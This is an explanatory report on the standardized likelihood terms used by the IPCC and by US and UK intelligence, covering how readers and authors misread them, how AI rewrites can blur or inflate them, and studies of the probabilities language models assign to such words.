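# AI drafting and the standardized uncertainty terms of the IPCC, intelligence agencies and similar bodies

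## How institutions fix the meaning of likelihood words

Some institutions give everyday words such as "likely" a fixed numerical meaning, so that authors use them consistently and readers can look up how probable a finding is. A list of such words is a calibrated uncertainty vocabulary, and a word or phrase on it that stands for a range of probability is a likelihood term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has such a vocabulary, as do intelligence agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom. In medicine, the GRADE system ties the wording of a conclusion to the certainty of the evidence. People now often ask language models to draft, rewrite or summarize documents that use such systems. Readers who see only the model's version depend on it to preserve the defined words, or at least their meanings.

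### The problem Sherman Kent described

The American effort to fix these words began with a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate, NIE 29-51, that a Soviet-bloc attack on the country that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had agreed on the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65-35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), ranged from about 20-80 to 80-20.

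The board had approved one sentence while its members disagreed on whether an attack was probable at all, and that perhaps shook Kent more than the misreading at the State Department. A fixed vocabulary is meant to prevent both problems. Authors have to agree on a range of probability before they choose a word, and readers are given the range each word stands for.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a key matching likelihood phrases to odds. They first attached odds to each of eleven phrases, but gave up because intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would recover them from the words. On their second attempt, they started with the numbers and defined five grades. "Almost certain" stood for 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" for 75% (give or take 12), "chances about even" for 50% (give or take 10), "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly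 not" for 7%. They kept "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they ruled that no adjective should ever go with it, a rule that "serious possibility" broke.

Many of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted his chart. They argued that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision and that many readers wouldn't register the defined meanings anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers, and it remains a good objection, since people still misread the scale even when it is in front of them. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. The chart never became a standard, and according to a CIA introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify "did not prevail". Pressure for a common standard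 returned after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2007 directive, ICD 203, put that mandate into the agencies' own rules.

### Three scales compared

Climate scientists had a similar difficulty. An IPCC report (2010) on the meeting that led to the panel's current scale explains that a scale is needed because common terms imply different things to different disciplines and in different languages. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) then set out the terms. The sixth report followed the same note, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the history of this language, and the IPCC's *Background material*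 (2026) for a February 2026 workshop still cites it.

US analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text of ICD 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which Defence Intelligence's *Communicating probability* (2023) dates to the early 2000s. The version below comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). A term's band is the range of probabilities that a scale assigns to it.

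| IPCC guidance note (2010) | ICD 203 (US) | Probability yardstick (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| virtually certain: 99–100% | almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: ≈95% to <100% |
| very likely: 90–100% | very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: ≈80% to ≈90% |
| likely: 66–100% | likely / probable: 55–80% | likely or probable: ≈55% to ≈75% |
| about as likely as not: 33–66% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: ≈40% to <50% |
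| unlikely: 0–33% | unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: ≈25% to ≈35% |
| very unlikely: 0–10% | very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: ≈10% to ≈20% |
| exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | remote chance: >0% to ≈5% |

IPCC authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of terms, separated by slashes in the table. It strongly discourages mixing them, and a product that does must carry a disclaimer.

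The IPCC and ICD 203 scales are constructed differently, although their rows line up. On the IPCC scale, every band from "likely" upward ends at 100%, so "likely" contains "very likely", which contains "virtually certain". In the lower half, "unlikely" similarly contains "very unlikely". Neighboring ICD 203 bands share only the boundary figure.

If a writer changes "very likely" to "likely", a true sentence stays true on the IPCC scale but tells the reader less, because "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "likely" means at least 66%. Under ICD 203, "very likely" means 80% to 95% and "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the same change makes the sentence false unless the probability is exactly 80%. The opposite change, from "likely" to "very likely", can make a true sentence false on both scales. For example, a probability of 70% is "likely" but not "very likely" on either scale.

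However, "still true" is a weak defense of the IPCC substitution. Readers reasonably assume that an author team chose the strongest term it could support, and teams do choose with care. Dethier (2023) describes one such choice in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*. Two studies gave 5–95% ranges for the warming that greenhouse gases caused between 1951 and 2010, and the smallest range covering both was 0.5°C to 1.3°C. Taken mechanically, that is a "very likely" range, but the IPCC called it "likely" to allow for sources of uncertainty that the statistics had left out. An editor who changed the term back to "very likely" to match the studies would undo that judgment.

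The British bands do not overlap and have gaps between them, such as the one between about 75% and about 80%. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The yardstick also has no term for even odds. It includes "realistic possibility" and gives it a percentage range, although Kent wanted to ban phrases that pair an adjective with "possibility".

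The differences matter in the middle of the range. An event with a 40% chance is "about as likely as not" for the IPCC, "unlikely" under ICD 203 and a "realistic possibility" on the British scale. An event with an 85% chance is only "likely" for the IPCC, but "very likely" for American analysts and "highly likely" for British ones. The IPCC's boundaries are also less exact than the table suggests. Mastrandrea and colleagues call them "fuzzy" and prefer a full probability distribution or a numerical range wherever authors have the information for one. They add that authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

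### Likelihood and confidence

That last rule depends on distinguishing a probability from the quality of the evidence behind it. Ten thousand tosses of a coin can justify putting the chance of heads at 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might choose the same figure, but a few tosses could then change that estimate substantially. A confidence level is a rating of how well a finding is supported, and all three institutions report it separately from likelihood.

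IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge confidence as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula connects them, so two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. Where agreement is low and evidence limited, authors report only those two ratings and no confidence level.

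When IPCC authors can quantify the uncertainty, they add a likelihood term to their confidence assessment. They should normally have high or very high confidence before assigning one, and in that case they don't need to state the confidence level. "Likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore normally implies at least high confidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also write that "confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically", which was new in 2010. Under the previous guidance, "very high confidence" had meant at least a nine-in-ten chance of being correct. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) explains that the new note kept the confidence terms but removed their numerical definitions. The same phrases therefore have a different meaning in older IPCC reports. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), a study of three IPCC special reports, cites continuing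 criticism that the distinctions between the evidence, confidence and likelihood scales are unclear.

IPCC authors often put both ratings in one sentence. The 2013 report, for example, called it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. In the 2021 report's *Summary for Policymakers*, which government delegates approved line by line, Allan, Arias and colleagues wrote that mid-latitude storm tracks have "likely" shifted poleward since the 1980s, with trends that differ markedly by season, and closed the sentence with "medium confidence".

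ICD 203 requires American analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for the judgment, but it forbids them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". People disagree about how well analysts follow this rule. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

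Even with confidence set aside, it is hard to say what kind of probability an IPCC likelihood is. A frequentist probability describes how often a method would be right over many repetitions, while a Bayesian one describes how strongly to believe a claim, given prior assumptions and the evidence. Dethier shows that the IPCC uses both. Its 2013 range for warming from greenhouse gases rests on frequentist intervals, and its range for the effect of doubled carbon dioxide rests on Bayesian ones. For human-caused warming, its sixth report chose a range wide enough to cover studies of both kinds and called it "likely". Neither definition fits that last range. Dethier proposes a "thin" interpretation, in which the number is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible the evidence is with the claim, by the best method available. If so, a policy analyst should be very careful about entering "likely"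 into a decision table as though it were an ordinary probability of 66% or more. A rewritten summary can still be checked against its source, because "likely" refers to the same band however the number is interpreted.

### What can happen to a term in a rewrite

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far, including the user's instructions and any document the user has pasted in. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It has learned these probabilities from a very large body of text, in which most writers who use "likely" have no scale in mind. When the model summarizes an IPCC finding, the source's "very likely" is in its input, and the model may well copy it. But "probably", "is expected to" and a plain "will" also make fluent sentences, and nothing in the basic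 procedure requires the model to use the defined term.

Formatting and placement also make the defined meaning easy to lose. The IPCC sets its likelihood terms in italics, as a footnote in the government draft of its 2021 summary explains, but copying into plain text removes this signal. The scale is often in a footnote or a separate document. If nobody supplies it, the model uses a default meaning, which is the number it attaches to a likelihood term without a scale.

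Keeping to a standardized vocabulary is a different skill from calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) separates research on how models interpret probability words from research on whether their stated confidence tracks their accuracy. On the second topic, it cites a review that found that the confidence models put into words is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than the confidence researchers can recover from their token probabilities. A model that is badly calibrated in its own answers could still copy an agency's "very likely" correctly. It could also reproduce every term in a report whose authors were overconfident.

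An invented finding in the IPCC's terms shows the effect a rewrite can have: "It is *likely* that summer flow in the river will decline by 2050 (*medium confidence*)."

| Outcome | Rewritten sentence | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Summer flow in the river will *likely* decline by 2050 (*medium confidence*). | 66–100%, medium confidence |
| Blurred | Summer flow in the river may decline by 2050. | No band, no confidence level |
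| Inflated | Summer flow in the river will decline by 2050. | A statement of fact |
| Scale confusion | There is a 55–80% chance that summer flow in the river will decline by 2050 (*medium confidence*). | The ICD 203 band for an IPCC term |

Blurring removes the probability band from a claim by dropping a defined term or replacing it with an undefined one. The replacement here is a hedge, an ordinary word that weakens a claim and has no fixed numerical meaning. "May" can describe a 5% or a 95% chance, and Kent listed it as a synonym for "possible", the word he reserved for things without odds. Readers of a blurred sentence can no longer tell a probable decline from a remote one, even though the sentence can look cautious and no one can call it wrong.

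Inflation is a change in wording that makes a claim sound more certain than its source. Changing "likely" to "very likely" inflates a claim. So does deleting "medium confidence" while keeping "likely", because under the IPCC's rules a likelihood term on its own implies high or very high confidence. Replacing "virtually certain", the top of the scale, with a plain statement of fact is also inflation. According to *Uncertainty*, a German delegate at the 2021 approval session asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors kept the qualifier because natural variability could mask the warming for a time.

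Scale confusion means reading or writing a term by another institution's definition. It appears in the table as a wrong number, but it can also happen when the wording stays the same. If a drafter copies an IPCC "likely" into a US intelligence product, a reader who knows ICD 203 will take it as 55–80%. Kent had already encountered this within one intelligence community, where photo-interpreters had their own definitions and what they labeled "probable" was "almost certain" on his chart.

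Translating between the scales takes more than swapping words. A drafter can usually translate an ICD 203 term safely into an IPCC term, because the IPCC's bands are nested and wide. A US "very likely" (80–95%) falls entirely within the IPCC's "likely", and a US "likely" falls within "more likely than not". In the other direction, an IPCC "likely" overlaps the ICD 203 bands for "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain", and a drafter cannot choose among them without the number behind the finding.

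## How people write, summarize and read the IPCC scale

People misused the IPCC's terms long before language models began rewriting them, so it is fairer to compare a model with people than with perfect accuracy. Some authors attach the wrong probabilities to the terms, summaries appear to lean toward the severe end of the reported ranges, and readers interpret most terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. A model can now do the writing, summarizing or reading. It can also grade people's work, as models do in the largest study of IPCC summaries.

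### What authors mean by their own terms

*ClimateX* (2023), a paper that tests language models on the IPCC's confidence ratings, cites Janzwood's finding that IPCC authors had broadly adopted the confidence scale across chapters and reports. It is less clear whether they all mean the same thing by it.

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment cycle in 2018. Of the 346 people who followed the survey link, many skipped questions. The researchers asked how familiar respondents were with the 2010 guidance note's rules on confidence, and how often they followed them.

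| Discipline (respondents) | Familiar or very familiar | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences (16) | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences (45) | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences (29) | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences (about 50) | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering (about 27) | 64% | 50% |

These groups are small. The 81% for physical scientists is 13 out of 16 people, so one more or one fewer would move it by six points. The ordering does fit respondents' comments, however. One wrote that social scientists struggle to convey findings about choices and values while "being shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines". Another asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

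Respondents also gave confidence levels where the note tells them not to. When evidence and agreement were both low, only 12% chose to give none.

The survey's questions about the numerical meaning of the terms are the most useful for judging models. Kause and colleagues asked each expert what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely". They paired each term with both high and medium confidence, and presented each pairing both on its own and inside an IPCC sentence, which made eight questions. They counted an answer as accurate if the whole range fell inside the official band. For "likely", 50% of answers were accurate with high confidence and 18% with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Among the 111 experts who named a single discipline, 29% got none of the eight right and about 5% got all of them right.

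This test is strict, since an expert who reads "likely" as 60–80% fails it even though most of that range lies inside the band. Authors can also look up the table when they write, so the survey is better evidence about their intuitions than about the published reports. But strict marking alone is unlikely to explain the drop from high to medium confidence. When the experts saw "medium confidence", they widened their ranges and moved both ends toward 50%. They let the quality of the evidence change the probability, which the guidance note forbids. In earlier interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some IPCC authors said they regarded the two scales as interchangeable.

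A language model that reads "likely (medium confidence)" as a weaker "likely" makes the same mistake as many IPCC authors, but the authors have colleagues and reviewers who may catch it.

### From the technical summary to the newspaper

An IPCC working group's report contains in-depth chapters, a technical summary and a Summary for Policymakers (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019). Journalists and officials mostly use the last of these. Each summary leaves out most of the text it condenses, so somebody has to choose which findings and figures to keep.

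Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, examined those choices across all six assessment reports, from 1990 to 2023. They compared the technical summaries with the Summaries for Policymakers, and the Summaries for Policymakers with coverage in ten major American and British outlets. For each comparison, they matched claims in the later document with their counterparts in the earlier one. They collected about 114,000 pairs and had language models score them.

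Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, gives a fuller account of the scoring. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) independently rated each pair on three measures:

- Severity shift is a movement of emphasis toward the more extreme end of the range that the source reports. The models scored it from −2 to +2, with 0 for no shift.
- Uncertainty compression is the removal of the IPCC's calibrated terms, such as "very likely". It comes close to what this report calls blurring.
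- Scenario salience is the selective use of results from particular emissions scenarios.

Severity shift was the main effect. From the technical summary to the Summary for Policymakers, it averaged 4% to 13% of the largest possible upward shift, depending on the assessment, with the peak in the 2007 report. Newspapers added another 5% to 9%. If the largest possible shift is +2, 13% is an average score of about a quarter of a point, as when 26 of every 100 pairs score +1 and the rest score 0. It doesn't mean that the summaries overstated warming or sea level by 13%.

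Such a shift can occur in reporting on sea level. In the sixth assessment, the projected rise by 2100 ran from 0.28 to 1.01 meters across the emissions scenarios. A journalist who writes "up to a meter" is accurate but omits the lower end. The omission need not change any likelihood term, so an editor who checked only that every "likely" was still there would pass the sentence.

Uncertainty compression played a smaller part, and scenario salience almost none. Galiani and colleagues write that both stages shift toward the severe end "while staying inside the IPCC's accepted scientific ranges". Pielke, who has long criticized climate research for relying on extreme scenarios, writes in the subtitle of his post that the Summary for Policymakers "systematically amplified climate science beyond what the underlying report actually says". That goes further than the finding, since a figure from inside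 a reported range does not go beyond the underlying report. Repeatedly choosing the top figure can still mislead, but "lean" describes this better than "beyond".

Pielke has a better point about scenarios. When a range spans several scenarios, its upper end usually comes from the one with the highest emissions, so a writer who stresses the upper end has in effect picked that scenario without naming it. Some of what the models scored as severity shift may therefore be scenario selection, so the finding of almost no scenario selection looks less secure.

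The study can't support Pielke's further claim that it "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists understate their findings, because its comparison begins at the technical summary. Pielke notes in the post that the study leaves out the earlier steps, from choosing scenarios to writing the chapters. If the chapters were cautious and the summary that followed leaned toward severity, the scores would be the same.

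Others made the finding sound more certain as they passed it on. Galiani and colleagues released it as a working paper in May 2026. Pielke calls it preliminary, despite the strong subtitle, but a column in The Spectator Australia that month presented it as "independent peer-reviewed research".

### Can models grade the summaries?

Language models have their own biases in interpreting words of certainty, which could affect the scoring. The scores from all three models showed the same direction of shift, although Gemini's were consistently lower. The results also held under five changes to the newspaper sample, including the removal of The Guardian, which leaned most toward severity, and of The Wall Street Journal, which leaned most the other way. One company's model or one newspaper is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern.

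A bias that all three models share is harder to rule out. A summary is shorter than its source and has fewer qualifications. If models tend to rate shorter, plainer claims as more severe, they will find a shift at every stage and in every assessment, which is the pattern Galiani and colleagues report. It would help if climate scientists scored a sample of the pairs without seeing the models' answers. Researchers could also swap the two texts in a pair and have the models score it again, since an unbiased scorer should return the same number with the opposite sign.

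Scoring errors probably affect the result for uncertainty compression the most. A model that treats "very likely" and "probably" as near-synonyms will miss the information lost when one replaces the other, so it will understate the effect. Comparisons between newspapers, or between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, are more reliable because a constant scoring error would mostly cancel out. Galiani and colleagues found similar patterns on both political sides.

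Even with perfect scoring, comparing the Summary for Policymakers with the technical summary can't show who caused the shift inside the IPCC, because lead authors and governments both shape the policymaker summary. An earlier study in *Science Advances* had a design better suited to that question and didn't need a language model as a judge. According to Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, its researchers used text analysis on eight policymaker summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments and compared at least the first and final drafts of each. This let them see what changed as policymakers' comments came in. In a handful of cases, large chunks of highly political material disappeared.

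A model that faithfully condenses a Summary for Policymakers will reproduce any slant already in it. Comparing the model's output with that summary alone will not reveal the slant, so anyone testing a model needs to choose the reference text carefully.

### What readers take the words to mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers interpret the IPCC's terms, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability that the report's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

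The researchers compared four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The third saw the official range printed beside the term in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range taken from within the official one.

Access to the table helped little. Excluding "more likely than not", only 6% of the ranges from readers without the table lay wholly inside the official band, compared with about 14% from readers with it. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates that fell outside the band from 53% to 41%. The medians below combine the two groups without printed numbers and, separately, the two groups with them.

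| Term | IPCC band | Median estimate, word alone | Median estimate, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70% in a sentence about past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. Budescu and colleagues call these readings regressive, meaning they fall closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A regressive reader underestimates the probability of warming trends the IPCC calls "very likely" and overestimates the probability of abrupt changes it calls "very unlikely".

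The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may be too high. To get enough sentences with those terms, the researchers rewrote four that had said "likely" or "very likely". These made up all three "unlikely" sentences and one of the three "very unlikely" ones. Readers then had to judge, for instance, how probable it was that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent, given that this was "very unlikely". Anyone who lost track of a negation would have given a high number and pushed the median up.

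Lay readers in 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages also interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them, as readers in Illinois had. Printing the numerical range beside the word again brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped people tell the terms apart. It also made readings more consistent across languages, which matters because the IPCC's reports are translated.

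Based on their experiment, Budescu and colleagues recommended keeping the words and printing a numerical range beside each one. Where the evidence allows, they suggested making that range narrower than the official one. An author could then write "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another, which would tell readers more than "likely" alone. In the experiment, 39% of the volunteers' own ranges stayed within the official bands when the printed ranges were narrow, compared with 22% when the printed ranges were the wide official ones.

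Even when the numerical range was printed in the same sentence, about four in ten best estimates fell outside it. A rewriting tool cannot be expected to remove that error, but it can make it worse by deleting the range as clutter.

### Why "unlikely" suggests disagreement

A reader can understand a stated probability correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants recruited in the United Kingdom.

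The phrases conveyed nearly the same probability. In the first experiment, participants put "unlikely" at 19% on average and "there is a small probability" at 15%. Both are well inside the IPCC's band for "unlikely", and far from the 33% that Budescu's readers gave after the more tangled sentences. But the phrases directed participants' attention differently. When participants had to complete a sentence saying that a flood was unlikely "because…", 91% chose a reason why it would not happen, such as the area being far from the river. For "a small probability", 43% did.

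Respondents then imagined a television discussion in which a climate scientist said that a 3°C rise was "unlikely". Asked whether this scientist agreed with the others on the panel, 53% said no, 15% said yes, and the rest couldn't say. When the scientist used the phrase "a small probability" instead, 26% said no and 25% said yes.

Juanchich and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that, in conversation, people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who has just given a higher estimate. In an earlier experiment, speakers tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, but "a chance" after hearing 10%. A listener who meets the word without that context may assume that the speaker is disagreeing with someone. The second is that people also use "unlikely" for outcomes beyond the range of the data. In the second experiment, participants saw a chart of sea-level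 projections from climate models and picked a value to complete a scientist's forecast. Of those completing an "unlikely" forecast, 60% chose a rise that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Participants who chose such values were also more likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues (46%, against 30% of those who chose a value from the models).

The fifth experiment is the closest to an actual IPCC report. In it, 802 people, chosen to represent the UK by gender, age and political preference, each read one of four statements attributed to the IPCC. They estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree.

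| Statement | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3°C | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3°C | 62 |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |

Reversing the sentence to use "likely" did not help when the new version contained a "not". The wording made no measurable difference to how concerned people felt, except in the sixth experiment, where "a small probability" raised concern.

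In the sixth experiment, the wording clearly affected perceived agreement about a low-emissions temperature projection, which was lower than many participants expected. The effect was not statistically significant for a high-emissions projection, and the wording made little difference for winter rainfall. The participants were members of the public, and Juanchich and colleagues say that further research should test whether the results hold for scientists and policymakers, who are most likely to read an IPCC summary closely.

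They advise using positive phrases for low probabilities that are backed by good evidence. An institution could adopt this advice by defining "a small probability" in its table. An editor or a language model can't adopt it alone, because the IPCC's table doesn't include that phrase, and replacing "unlikely" with it would leave the sentence without a defined probability range. Printing "unlikely (0–33%)" keeps the defined term and adds numbers, which did well in the fifth experiment. But that experiment tested numbers alone, so it is still unclear whether a printed range would offset the suggestion of dissent in "unlikely".

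## What numbers models attach to likelihood words

Researchers can measure a model's default meaning for a word such as "likely" by asking it what probability the word means, without giving it a scale. This default does no harm when the model copies a defined term unchanged, but it matters when the model picks a word for a percentage, gives a percentage for a word, or replaces one likelihood word with another.

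Models have only fairly recently had usable defaults for likelihood words. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested whether GPT-2 scored a sentence better with a fitting probability word than with one at least 40 percentage points off. It did so 46% of the time, slightly below chance. Two human annotators got about 90% right on the same task.

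### Nineteen models and eleven words

The broadest recent test is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, which covers 19 models from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", one at a time, and asked for only a whole number between 0 and 100. They repeated each question ten times. The prompt did not use the expression in a sentence or include any institution's scale. They compared the answers with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of how people interpret such words.

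On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave them similar numbers. They came closest to people's numbers on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but this is weak evidence because the prompt defined 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening. A model only had to match each word to its label.

Models tended to give the other words higher numbers than people do. The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at 37. The human average is a little misleading, because respondents in the older studies split into one group that put "possible" near zero and another that put it near 50. The models' answers look like the second group's.

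In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues report a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions" such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but their tests show statistically significant upward shifts for both positive and negative words. The shift was larger for negative words, by an average of 2.1 percentage points and a median of 0.9. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5% in one test and 6.7% in another, and with a different prompt the extra shift was not significant. In the body of the paper, they call the extra shift "suggestive rather than established", which fits these results better than the abstract's wording.

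That different prompt required a short explanation along with the number. Most models varied less between runs, but the upward shift remained, and some of the smaller models moved further from people's estimates for "possible" and "probable". GPT-5.4 nano sometimes inverted the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" 1% in one run because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. The prompt listed the number before the reason, so many of the explanations probably came after the number was already fixed. The test would be worth repeating with the order reversed.

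### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave the model a number and asked for the word or phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the first number and the second, averaged over 150 round trips.

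A model that answers 50 to every question has an average error of 25, so a useful model has to do better than that. A model that uses only a few numbers can't reach an average error of zero. If it uses *k* numbers, the best it can do is divide the scale into *k* equal stretches, each 100/*k* wide, and answer with the midpoint of the right one. A random number is on average a quarter of a stretch from the midpoint, so the smallest possible average error is 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its average error could not be lower than about 1.7.

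GPT-5.5 had the lowest actual error, at 4.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were at 6.0 and 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was at 15. Qwen 14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had errors between 26 and 28, worse than if they had always answered 50.

However, not all four models were answering at random. The researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing did as well as the real one. Only Mistral 7B was indistinguishable from chance on every version of the test, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. The numbers from Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano depended on the input, though not in a useful way. GPT-5.4 nano, the only proprietary model of the four, was therefore distinguishable from chance, although the paper's discussion places both proprietary and open-weight models in the chance-level group.

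Under ICD 203, "roughly even chance" covers only ten percentage points, so even a five-point error can move a judgment into another band. Small models are a poor choice for any drafting process that converts figures into words and later converts the words back into figures.

### Words and their opposites

If "likely" means 80%, it would be tidy for "unlikely" to mean 20%. Petridis and colleagues measure the departure from this symmetry with a complementarity gap:

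D = mean(word) + mean(opposite) − 100

A gap of zero means the two words mirror each other around 50. The same formula works for official scales if the midpoint of each band replaces the mean. For the IPCC, the midpoint of "likely" is 83 and that of "unlikely" is 16.5, so D = 83 + 16.5 − 100 = −0.5. The half point comes from rounding two-thirds and one-third down to 66 and 33. For ICD 203, D = 67.5 + 32.5 − 100 = 0.

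| Pair | 19 models | People | IPCC midpoints | ICD 203 midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likely / unlikely | −4.3 | −15 | −0.5 | 0 |
| very likely / very unlikely | −4.3 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| probable / improbable | −8.8 | −16 | not on the scale | 0 |

The gap matters when an editor changes "the dam is likely to hold" to "the dam is unlikely to fail". On either official scale, the probability stays about the same, but a person who goes by everyday meanings hears a stronger claim. The first version puts the chance of holding at mean("likely"), and the second puts it at 100 − mean("unlikely"). The difference is −D, or 15 points for people and about 4 for the average model. A model could therefore make a change that barely alters the probability by its own defaults but still inflates the claim for its readers.

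A model can have a small gap and still have the wrong numbers, since the pairs 83 and 17, 67.5 and 32.5, and 51 and 49 all have a gap of zero. The models have smaller gaps than people because their numbers are higher. The model averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 11 points more than the human averages, while those for the two "very" terms add up to only about 3 points more. Individual models also differ a good deal, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points on the "likely" pair.

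### GPT-4 in sentences, with pronouns and in Chinese

An older study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), inserted 17 expressions into short statements such as "They will {} launch before us" and asked several models for a probability. It compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the respondents on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. The 2026 journal version reports differences on 13 of the 17, according to *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the researchers' own institute.

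GPT-4's median matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 15 points away for "likely". The survey median for "likely" was 70%, and Ballon describes GPT-4's figure as close to four-fifths where people mean about two-thirds, so GPT-4's median was probably around 80% to 85%. GPT-3.5's numbers were generally closer to people's than those of the more capable GPT-4.

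The comparison is harder to interpret because the prompt asked, "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" The model's answer may reflect its own opinion of the event as well as its reading of the word.

When Tang and colleagues then used sentences about "he" or "she", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave less varied answers than for neutral sentences, sometimes a single number for every sentence. Switching between the two pronouns made no significant difference for either model in the preprint, although Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, writes that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". Pronouns may not be the cause of the less varied answers, because the gendered sentences were all about personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, whereas the neutral ones ranged from art exhibitions to military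 airfields.

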